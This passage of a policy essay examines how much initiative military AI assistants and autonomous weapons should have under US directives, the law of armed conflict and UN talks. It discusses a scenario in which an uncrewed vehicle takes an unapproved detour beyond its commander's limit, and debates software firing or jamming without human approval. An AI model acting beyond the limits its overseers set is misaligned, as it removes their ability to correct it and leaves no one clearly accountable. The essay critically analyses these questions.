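- Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against materiel targets.
- Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

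The exemption for defending bases exists because nobody can approve twenty interceptions one by one in half a minute. It depends on what a weapon is for and whether an operator can stop it, regardless of its past accuracy. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would therefore probably be exempt, despite the friendly-fire accidents of 2003.

Whether an uncrewed wingman needs senior review depends on its task. One that fires only at aircraft the F-22 pilot has picked does not need it. One that shoots down missiles flying at the F-22 might be exempt because it is defending a crewed platform. One that patrols an area and attacks any intruder it finds would probably need approval. The published accounts of the February 2026 F-22 flight don't reveal which of these tasks the MQ-20 was practising.

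The overnight software updates that the Air Force wants complicate this further. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. A new search pattern would presumably not need a review, but software that recognises a new kind of target might. Someone has to decide each time whether the change is substantial, and a team with an overnight deadline will have reasons to consider its change small.

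The directive does not ban any kind of autonomous weapon outright, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, calls the 2023 text the first major update since 2012, when he led the group that drafted the original. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense at the time thought the update made the review procedure clearer without adding any major new limits.

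It is also unclear how often anyone has used the procedure. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual systems. The review may deter developers from proposing such weapons, or the exemptions may cover everything they have wanted to build, but outsiders can't tell which from the public record.

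### The revision and the targeting doctrine

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June 2026 to update the directive. The deadline passed on 3 September. News searches found no updated version, though the Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it.

The memorandum doesn't specify whether the update should loosen or tighten the rules. It calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that respect the chain of command. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which a person on the loop can do without approving anything in advance. The Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) quotes Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, who is more cautious. He can imagine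 AI determining what to hit, but thinks people must first be confident that it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered".

The memorandum also requires agencies to make sure that no company can block, degrade or secretly alter an AI system on which a mission depends. The Associated Press reports a related dispute in which the AI company Anthropic wanted contractual assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted on being able to use it for any purpose the Pentagon considered lawful. If the Pentagon's position prevails, only the government, not suppliers, will set limits on an assistant's initiative.

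In April 2026 the Pentagon also approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how US forces decide what to fire at. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon hasn't released it, and the public knows its contents through Bloomberg's reporting, which NDTV carried. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

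The quoted passage combines two changes that can happen separately. If software starts an attack plan and then waits for an officer's approval, the AI has the initiative but the human is still in the loop. "Human monitoring" suggests weaker control, where the action goes ahead while somebody watches. For a weapon, that would be an operator-supervised autonomous system, and the 2023 directive would require senior review unless an exemption applied. Doctrine doesn't remove that requirement, though an updated directive could.

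A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This is compatible with the doctrine, because the new chapter describes a possible future. The same official said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", which leaves room for software to start whatever the Pentagon considers less than critical. The doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and acknowledges that such systems need unambiguous ethical guidelines, but according to Bloomberg it doesn't provide them.

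### What the law asks of commanders

The law of armed conflict applies whatever the directive permits. It imposes three main duties on the people who plan, order and carry out attacks:

- Distinction. They may attack combatants and military objectives, but not civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality. They may not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.
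- Precautions. They must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means that reduce harm to civilians, and cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

Suppose the scout group has permission to destroy the radar. The aircraft commander first needs good grounds to believe that the radar guides missiles and doesn't belong to a civilian airfield. If a farmhouse is next to the radar, the commander has to weigh the danger to the people inside against the value of a safe route for the transports, and consider whether a smaller weapon or another angle would be enough. If a school bus then stops beside the radar, the commander has to reconsider the attack and must be able to call off the aircraft.

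None of these duties passes to the software. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) that the commander remains accountable because "you cannot hold a machine accountable for a violation of the law". The law does not list the actions that software may start, but a commander who lets software start an attack must still be able to meet all three duties. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) says the operator may not know exactly which target the weapon will strike, or when and where. That would make the duties difficult to meet.

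The law, too, treats force differently from other actions. Its rules on proportionality apply to attacks, which the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines as acts of violence. Jamming a military radar is not normally violent, so an assistant that starts a jammer is not normally making an attack. But forces must take "constant care" to spare civilians in all their operations, and a jammer that also disrupted an airliner's navigation could endanger several hundred people.

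### When a wingman buys time

The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends partly on their equipment. In the Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025), the lawyer Davit Khachatryan applies this to the YFQ-44A Fury, an uncrewed jet. The law judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them at the time. A pilot dodging a missile can check very little, so the law excuses some mistakes. If an uncrewed aircraft flies ahead, draws the fire and sends back a second view of the target, the pilot can check more and has less excuse for mistakes. Khachatryan calls this the accountability paradox.

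Suppose a pilot who used to have four seconds to judge a target now has forty (the numbers are invented). Mistaking a tanker for a similar-looking launcher may have been understandable in four seconds, but in forty the pilot could have compared the two camera views and noticed the difference, and an investigator could reasonably ask why that didn't happen. The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, but Khachatryan writes that the country applies the same standard through customary law and the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*.

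The argument holds only if the pilot is free to use the extra time. If the wingman itself needs 30 seconds of attention, as in the earlier fan-out example, the pilot has only ten of the forty left for the target. Jamming or false data could use up those as well. Khachatryan accepts that a pilot with several wingmen may struggle to notice when their information has become unreliable, but suggests that the law may still fault the pilot for missing it. This seems harsh if the pilot had no practical way of checking. A fairer test would count the time and information the pilot actually had for the decision, not what the system was supposed to provide. The article cites no court or investigation that has applied the higher standard to a wingman, so its claim remains a prediction about how lawyers will reason.

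Investigators would need good records to apply either test. Khachatryan wants each aircraft to store its software version, the sensor data it sent to the pilot, the times of all cues and warnings, and every human override. He also proposes trials in which the system deliberately misidentifies something to see whether the operator objects. He would require a guaranteed maximum delay for overrides, even under jamming. Without that limit, an override could arrive too late to fulfil the duty to cancel an attack.

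He also argues that legal reviews must change. Lawyers traditionally assume that a weapon will keep behaving as it did when they reviewed it, but a wingman may behave differently after an update. He would require a new review after major updates, new training data or unexpected behaviour in the field.

Recent Pentagon policy on counter-drone equipment puts more weight on speed. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Hegseth ordered lawyers in September 2026 to review such weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Passive sensors and other equipment that isn't a weapon won't face extensive review. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. The memo covers only counter-drone defences and doesn't change the rules on when troops may use those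 defences. If the Pentagon treated wingmen the same way, even a ten-day review would be slow for software that changes overnight, and the lawyers would have to rely on the developers to tell them which changes matter.

### Positions at the UN talks

Governments have discussed international limits since 2014 under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 member states take decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the number of states that support using that draft as a basis for negotiation grew from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later.

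The counts of supporting states differ because they measure support for different proposals. KCLU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that at least 50 states wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, reports that around 100 favoured binding rules fairly soon. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiation of an instrument, a looser demand that states can support for different reasons.

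NATO's members don't share one position. France, Germany and Italy wanted the strict timetable, and Belgium and six other countries formally proposed negotiating a binding agreement. The United States opposed binding rules and suggested five years of talks on voluntary guidelines. Britain's position is less clear. In 2023 Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic listed Britain, China, Turkey, India and others as countries that were investing heavily in military AI and had consistently resisted negotiating a treaty. The clinic is a critic of such weapons, and its list doesn't establish what Britain or China wanted by late 2026.

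The states that use these technologies in war also disagree about binding rules. Russia and Israel opposed them. Ukraine, which relies heavily on drones against Russia, was among the states that supported or were open to a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ended in the early hours of 21 November after overnight talks. Russia had delayed the start by objecting to the agenda. The members agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons but left open whether it will be binding. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

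In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls this a "significant achievement" that keeps a binding treaty possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, because the experts may now recommend a binding protocol, which is new, but the states that opposed one can still block it in 2028. Supporters could also write their own treaty outside the convention, as they did with landmines. The landmine treaty binds only the countries that joined it, which do not include the United States.

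Even the treaty that the ICRC wants would not restrict most of what an assistant starts on its own. It would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrict the others. A missile-armed aircraft that finds and attacks launchers by itself would face at least restrictions. The treaty generally wouldn't cover an assistant that changes a map, points a camera or proposes a target to an officer, because it doesn't select and engage targets.

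### Who may set the limits next

The planned US Autonomous Warfare Command could shift some influence over these limits within the Pentagon. Hegseth announced it in September 2026, and Project Agincourt, the team setting it up, aims for a first working version by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) lists deadlines for matters such as the commander's nomination, career fields and powers to buy equipment, but none for new rules on force. Unless the updated directive changes the procedure, the under secretaries and the vice chairman will continue to approve autonomous weapons. The new commander, like the heads of the other combatant commands, would have to keep those weapons within their approved uses.

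The new command's influence is more likely to come through money and testing. The National Law Review expects the Pentagon office behind the project to become the main influence on autonomous-systems policy, funding recommendations and testing priorities for the next few years. That office must also get such systems into service quickly.

Congress may impose its own terms. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would create a similar command with authority over its own operational tests. A separate Pentagon testing director now sets the standards for such tests and evaluates whether the weapons that office oversees have met them. An independent evaluator would matter more if the command that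 needs a weapon also ran the tests, because much of the evidence that the weapon stays within its limits would come from the people waiting to use it.

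## Should an assistant have the initiative of a human subordinate?

Armies had to decide how much junior officers may do without orders long before they had software. Most Western armies now claim to follow mission command, in which commanders set a purpose and limits and let subordinates choose the method. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, promoted an early form of it because he thought no plan reliably held beyond the first clash with the enemy's main force. Some people who want machines to have more initiative argue from this tradition that if a lieutenant may act on the commander's purpose when the orders no longer fit the situation, perhaps an assistant should too.

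A lieutenant has considerable freedom to act. Under *ADP 6-0* (2019), the US Army's manual on mission command, subordinates "must depart from their orders" if they can't reach their commander or have little time to seize an opportunity. If they are unsure whether to ask or act, they should act, provided they stay within the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and the situation it should produce. They report to the commander when they can.

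Commanders still keep some decisions for themselves, and they control subordinates more tightly when several units must closely coordinate their movements. The manual gives the example of the flight and landing of an air assault, which may well be what the transport helicopters are doing when they come through the valley. If so, a scout crew supporting them would have less latitude than the general rule suggests.

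Mission command lets subordinates choose how to carry out their orders, and depart from those orders when the purpose requires it. Mission autonomy software already chooses methods, for instance when it plans a route for the order "search that valley". The dispute is mostly about whether an assistant should also be allowed to depart from its orders.

### Which principles can a machine meet?

The Army manual bases mission command on seven principles. In 2020, the security scholar Robert Bunker assessed how far they could apply to armed robots. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) revised his conclusions. The last column applies the principles to the scout group.

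| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues | What the scout group's software could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | Not reassessed | Pass tests on situations that the testers thought of |
| Mutual trust | No | No | Earn the crew's confidence, but not trust them back |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, as "functional confidence" | Use the same map, plan and constraints as the crew |
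| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | Compare a plan with conditions that someone has written down |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | Turn a task into a route and sensor settings |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within functional bounds | Choose freely inside the limits |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | Calculate a risk and compare it with a threshold that a person set |

Under mission command, subordinates act more readily if they trust their commander to back them. Software doesn't need that encouragement, so its inability to trust does little harm. The commander's trust in the subordinate is harder to replace. Over months of training together, a commander gets to know a lieutenant's character, which is some guide to what the lieutenant will do in a situation nobody rehearsed. Test results are a poorer guide to what software will do in such a situation. According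 to a summary by AUSA, the US Army's professional association, Bunker objects that machines have no morals or emotions and don't understand "honor, integrity or self-sacrifice".

The word "subordinate" can also mislead the people who work with the machine. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its reward function. Soldiers could easily mistake this for loyalty, and might then rely on the vehicle in ways its programming doesn't justify.

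Hepworth and colleagues are more cautious about shared understanding in their text than in their table. They call it an open research problem and note that existing studies measure only how well people understand the machine. No one has settled what the machine's half of a shared understanding would be, or measured it.

Both assessments also seem to overrate software's ability to accept risk. Software can calculate that a route carries a one in ten chance of losing the aircraft, but a person has to decide whether the mission is worth that risk, because the software has nothing of its own at stake.

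### A detour of 7%

Hepworth and colleagues base most of their upgrades on a story they wrote. A commander under fire has to get an unconscious soldier to surgery. The area is too dangerous for air evacuation, so an uncrewed ground vehicle takes the casualty. The vehicle proposes three routes. The commander picks the partly covered one and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and to send a notification with a recommendation if a deviation adds more than 5% to the travel time.

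The vehicle raises more dust than expected, so it slows down, adding 2 to 3%, and reports the change. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. A detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, detects that it hasn't got through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander's approval arrives when the vehicle is already partway round.

This appears in the table as initiative within bounds, but the vehicle went outside the bound. Hepworth and colleagues call the 5% the commander's allowable limit and describe the detour as originally unapproved, so their story illustrates a departure from orders. One could instead read the 5% as a trigger for a report, in which case the vehicle obeyed as far as its radio allowed. The Army would expect a human driver to depart from orders here, but that is much more to claim for a machine than choosing a route within limits.

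The details of the story also favor the vehicle. On a one-hour journey, the difference between 5% and 7% is 72 seconds. The casualty stays stable, the other track is clear, and the commander agrees. But friendly artillery might have been about to shell the other track, and the commander might have set a tight limit to keep the vehicle off it. Armies accept the same risk from a human driver with a dead radio because they have some idea of how good trained drivers' judgment is. Nobody has any such idea about the vehicle's judgment, because the vehicle doesn't exist.

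### The case for more initiative

The best argument for initiative is that an enemy can use jamming to block any action that needs approval, as described earlier. Hepworth and colleagues argue that delegating decisions makes the force harder to disable. This is clearly right about routes in the scout group, because a camera aircraft that has to wait for approval to change its route may fly on into the radar's coverage.

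Speed matters more for the scout group's own jammer. Suppose the enemy battery needs 15 seconds from detecting an aircraft to firing at it, and the commander needs 20 seconds to read and approve a request (both numbers are invented). If the jammer needs approval each time, it always starts too late. Opponents whose machines don't wait for approval make such gaps more common, and an overloaded commander makes them longer. Moltke described the same overload among officers, writing that a commander who keeps intervening takes over others' work and adds to his own tasks until he can't do them all.

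These arguments are weaker for the missile aircraft, because the helicopter can drop behind the ridge in seconds, and the group then usually has time to ask before it attacks a radar. An enemy acting quickly doesn't help anyone identify a target more accurately. Even under mission command, the Army manual allows commanders to accept risks but not to gamble, which it describes as risking the force without reasonable information about the outcome.

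Supporters of initiative can reply that waiting is also a decision, and that the transports may be lost because of it. This is true if the transports are already in the valley, but if they are still twenty minutes away, someone can hold them back. Anyone who defends initiative on grounds of speed therefore has to make the case separately for each action.

### The case for less

Suppose the commander ordered the camera aircraft to stay west of the river, and the link is now down. The aircraft can't identify the radar from the west bank. Crossing the river for 30 seconds would let it do so, which would plainly help get the transports through safely. A human pilot would wonder why the commander chose the river. Crossing is foolish if another unit's artillery is firing on the east bank, but sensible if the river was just a convenient line on the map. The pilot may remember the reason from the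 briefing or guess it from experience. The software has the boundary and perhaps the mission's purpose, but it has the reason for the boundary only if someone entered it.

A commander can write exceptions into an order, or mark each limit as firm or flexible. For example, the order might be to stay west of the river except for up to a minute to identify a threat to the transports. This is useful, and it would improve many orders to humans as well, but a crossing that the commander foresaw and allowed is not a departure from the order. Better exceptions don't help with situations that the commander did not foresee, which are largely why mission command exists.

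A second objection is that nobody can punish a machine. A lieutenant knows that starting a jammer against orders may lead to a court martial. Software doesn't need that deterrent, because it doesn't panic or want revenge and an army can rewrite it if it is faulty, but the question of who answers for a death remains. A human subordinate who does wrong is accountable to the commander for the use of delegated authority, and the commander is responsible to those above. If software takes the subordinate's place, only the commander is left to answer. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups include the erosion of accountability among their reasons for a treaty.

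Hepworth and colleagues think the gap is only apparent, because a series of human decisions always leads up to a machine's deployment. They would hold the whole military unit accountable, as armed forces often do already. But holding several people accountable for small, reasonable decisions is a poor substitute for holding one person accountable for a wrong one. Investigators might find that the developers tested the machine properly, the officers certified it properly and the commander relied on both, which would leave nobody to blame. That matters little after a needless detour but a great deal if the missile aircraft has killed a farmer's family.

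Assistants that share software can also make the same mistake across a whole fleet. If a hundred crews each have an independent 2% chance of misjudging a certain situation, on average two will do so, and the chance that ten or more do is below 1 in 10,000. If a hundred aircraft run the same software, with a 2% chance that it misjudges that situation in every one of them, the average is still two, but there is a 1 in 50 chance that all hundred go wrong together. The force loses some time if the mistake is a detour, but a hundred jammers starting at once reveal the whole force. The 2% estimate also no longer applies if an enemy discovers the mistake, because the enemy can then provoke it.

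Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Losing the Loop*, two essays for the US National Defense University, that without continuous validation, people may judge a system's decisions by data the same system produced, so that errors reinforce themselves and spread.

In defence of the software, crews aren't independent either, because they share training and doctrine. One update can correct every aircraft, whereas retraining a hundred crews takes months. A force could also buy different software for different aircraft. These replies are strong for decisions about routes, where the first failure is usually survivable, but weaker for decisions about missiles, because the update comes after the first failure.

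### Control at the moment of action, or earlier?

Campaigners for meaningful human control want a person to understand what a weapon is doing and be able to stop it. Hepworth and colleagues find it paradoxical to build an autonomous system and then restrict it to what a supervisor can follow. They would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command", under which the human sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine handles the execution.

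Devitt had already used the term in *Meaningful human command* (2023), for control that commanders exercise through "advance control directives". These are modeled on advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they want in case they later can't speak for themselves. A commander would likewise decide in advance what a machine may do in a range of situations. The comparison is apt, but it also shows the idea's weakness, because commanders can't foresee every situation, just as patients can't foresee every illness.

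The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. According to Hepworth and colleagues, definitions of meaningful human control usually share four elements: trained and informed operators, the means and time to intervene, a predictable and well-tested design, and accountability throughout the system's life. Of these, only intervention has to happen during the action. The ICRC (2026) also backs rules that apply long before the action, such as a ban on using autonomous weapons if their effects can't be anticipated and limited as the law requires.

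Everyone in this dispute also agrees that responsibility stays with people. The Army manual lets commanders delegate authority but not responsibility, and campaigners welcomed similar wording in the UN talks. The two sides draw opposite conclusions from this. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that responsibility means something only if humans have meaningful control over the weapon. Hepworth and colleagues reply that commanders already answer for soldiers they can't watch.

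Amy Pritchett, who heads the aerospace engineering department at Penn State, has described the problems that arise in civil aviation when software has the authority to act but the pilot has the responsibility. According to Aerospace America (2026), she points out that a pilot can delegate authority to software and revoke it, but remains legally responsible for the flight. The pilot then has to watch for rare failures, which people do badly, and take over immediately when one occurs. If an assistant reroutes a helicopter into a power cable, the pilot is responsible for a decision there was no time to check.

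Pritchett wants software that explains its strategy, recognises when it is reaching its limits and asks for help. That would work well for the helicopter's route. It would also work well for jamming, unless the aircraft loses its link and cannot ask for help.

Setting the limits in advance meets part of her complaint, because commanders then answer for something they decided rather than something they failed to notice. Holding them responsible is fair only if they understood what the limits would allow. Annett and Giordano also warn that as machines do more, human authority shifts to the earlier stages of design, programming and authorisation, and spreads over so many people that it becomes unclear who decided. Suppose the jammer starts by itself at the wrong moment. An engineer set its confidence threshold, an officer in the command post approved the time window, and the aircraft commander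 launched it. Each could sincerely say that somebody else made the decision. The essays contain no data on how often this happens. With a log of who approved which limit, an investigator would at least know where to start.

In the second essay, Annett and Giordano accept human involvement either when a decision is made or earlier, through the system's design. They propose mandatory human checkpoints for actions that would escalate the fight, deeper human involvement when the risk is high, and more autonomy when time is short. The camera aircraft could then change its route freely, while starting the jammer might require a checkpoint and firing a missile surely would. But firing can be both risky and urgent, and the scheme would then require more human involvement and more autonomy at once.

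### Where the two sides part

Governments have the same disagreement. The chair of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons asked them, as quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, whether people could exercise control indirectly, for instance before the system selects and engages a target. Much of the control in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, comes early. People limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, and the system may not "significantly" change its mission parameters without a human. The draft also calls for timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism for the weapon to disable itself, so a weapon that nobody can recall might still comply.

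The wording changed before the experts adopted their report in September 2026, but the disagreement remained. In an unofficial United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate says that the text doesn't require constant direct control and allows autonomous functions within parameters that a human has authorised. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate insists that humans must always remain in control.

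This disagreement matters little for two of the scout group's three decisions. Neither side objects if the camera aircraft picks its own way around a hill. Both could probably accept a jammer that starts by itself within an area and period approved by the command post, though critics would want to know what else it might disrupt. If the command post has kept that decision for itself, the analogy with a subordinate doesn't justify letting the software start the jammer, because a human subordinate would have no authority to start it either.

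The two sides disagree about when the missile aircraft may fire. Suppose the command post approved an attack on this particular radar eight minutes ago. The link has since failed, the transports are in the valley, and the radar has begun to track them. Those who place control earlier would let the aircraft fire if the radar is still in the same place and the approval hasn't expired, because a human chose the target. Those who want control at the moment of action would not let it fire, because the situation may have changed in those eight minutes. If a school bus has stopped beside the radar, nobody can call off the attack. They would say that the transports shouldn't have entered the valley without a working link.

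A crewed aircraft with a dead radio could fire on the same approval, but its pilot would look at the site first and might see the bus.

Neither side can insist on a human decision at the last instant, because many missiles can't be recalled once they are in the air, and few people would trust a day-old approval against a target that moves. So the two sides disagree partly about how old the last human judgement may be and partly about what it may cover. The UN chair made much the same distinction as the US directive, between a particular group of targets and a general type. Software ordered to destroy any radar in the valley would choose targets that no human has looked at. A commander can give that order to a lieutenant because the lieutenant will look at each radar before deciding whether to attack it.
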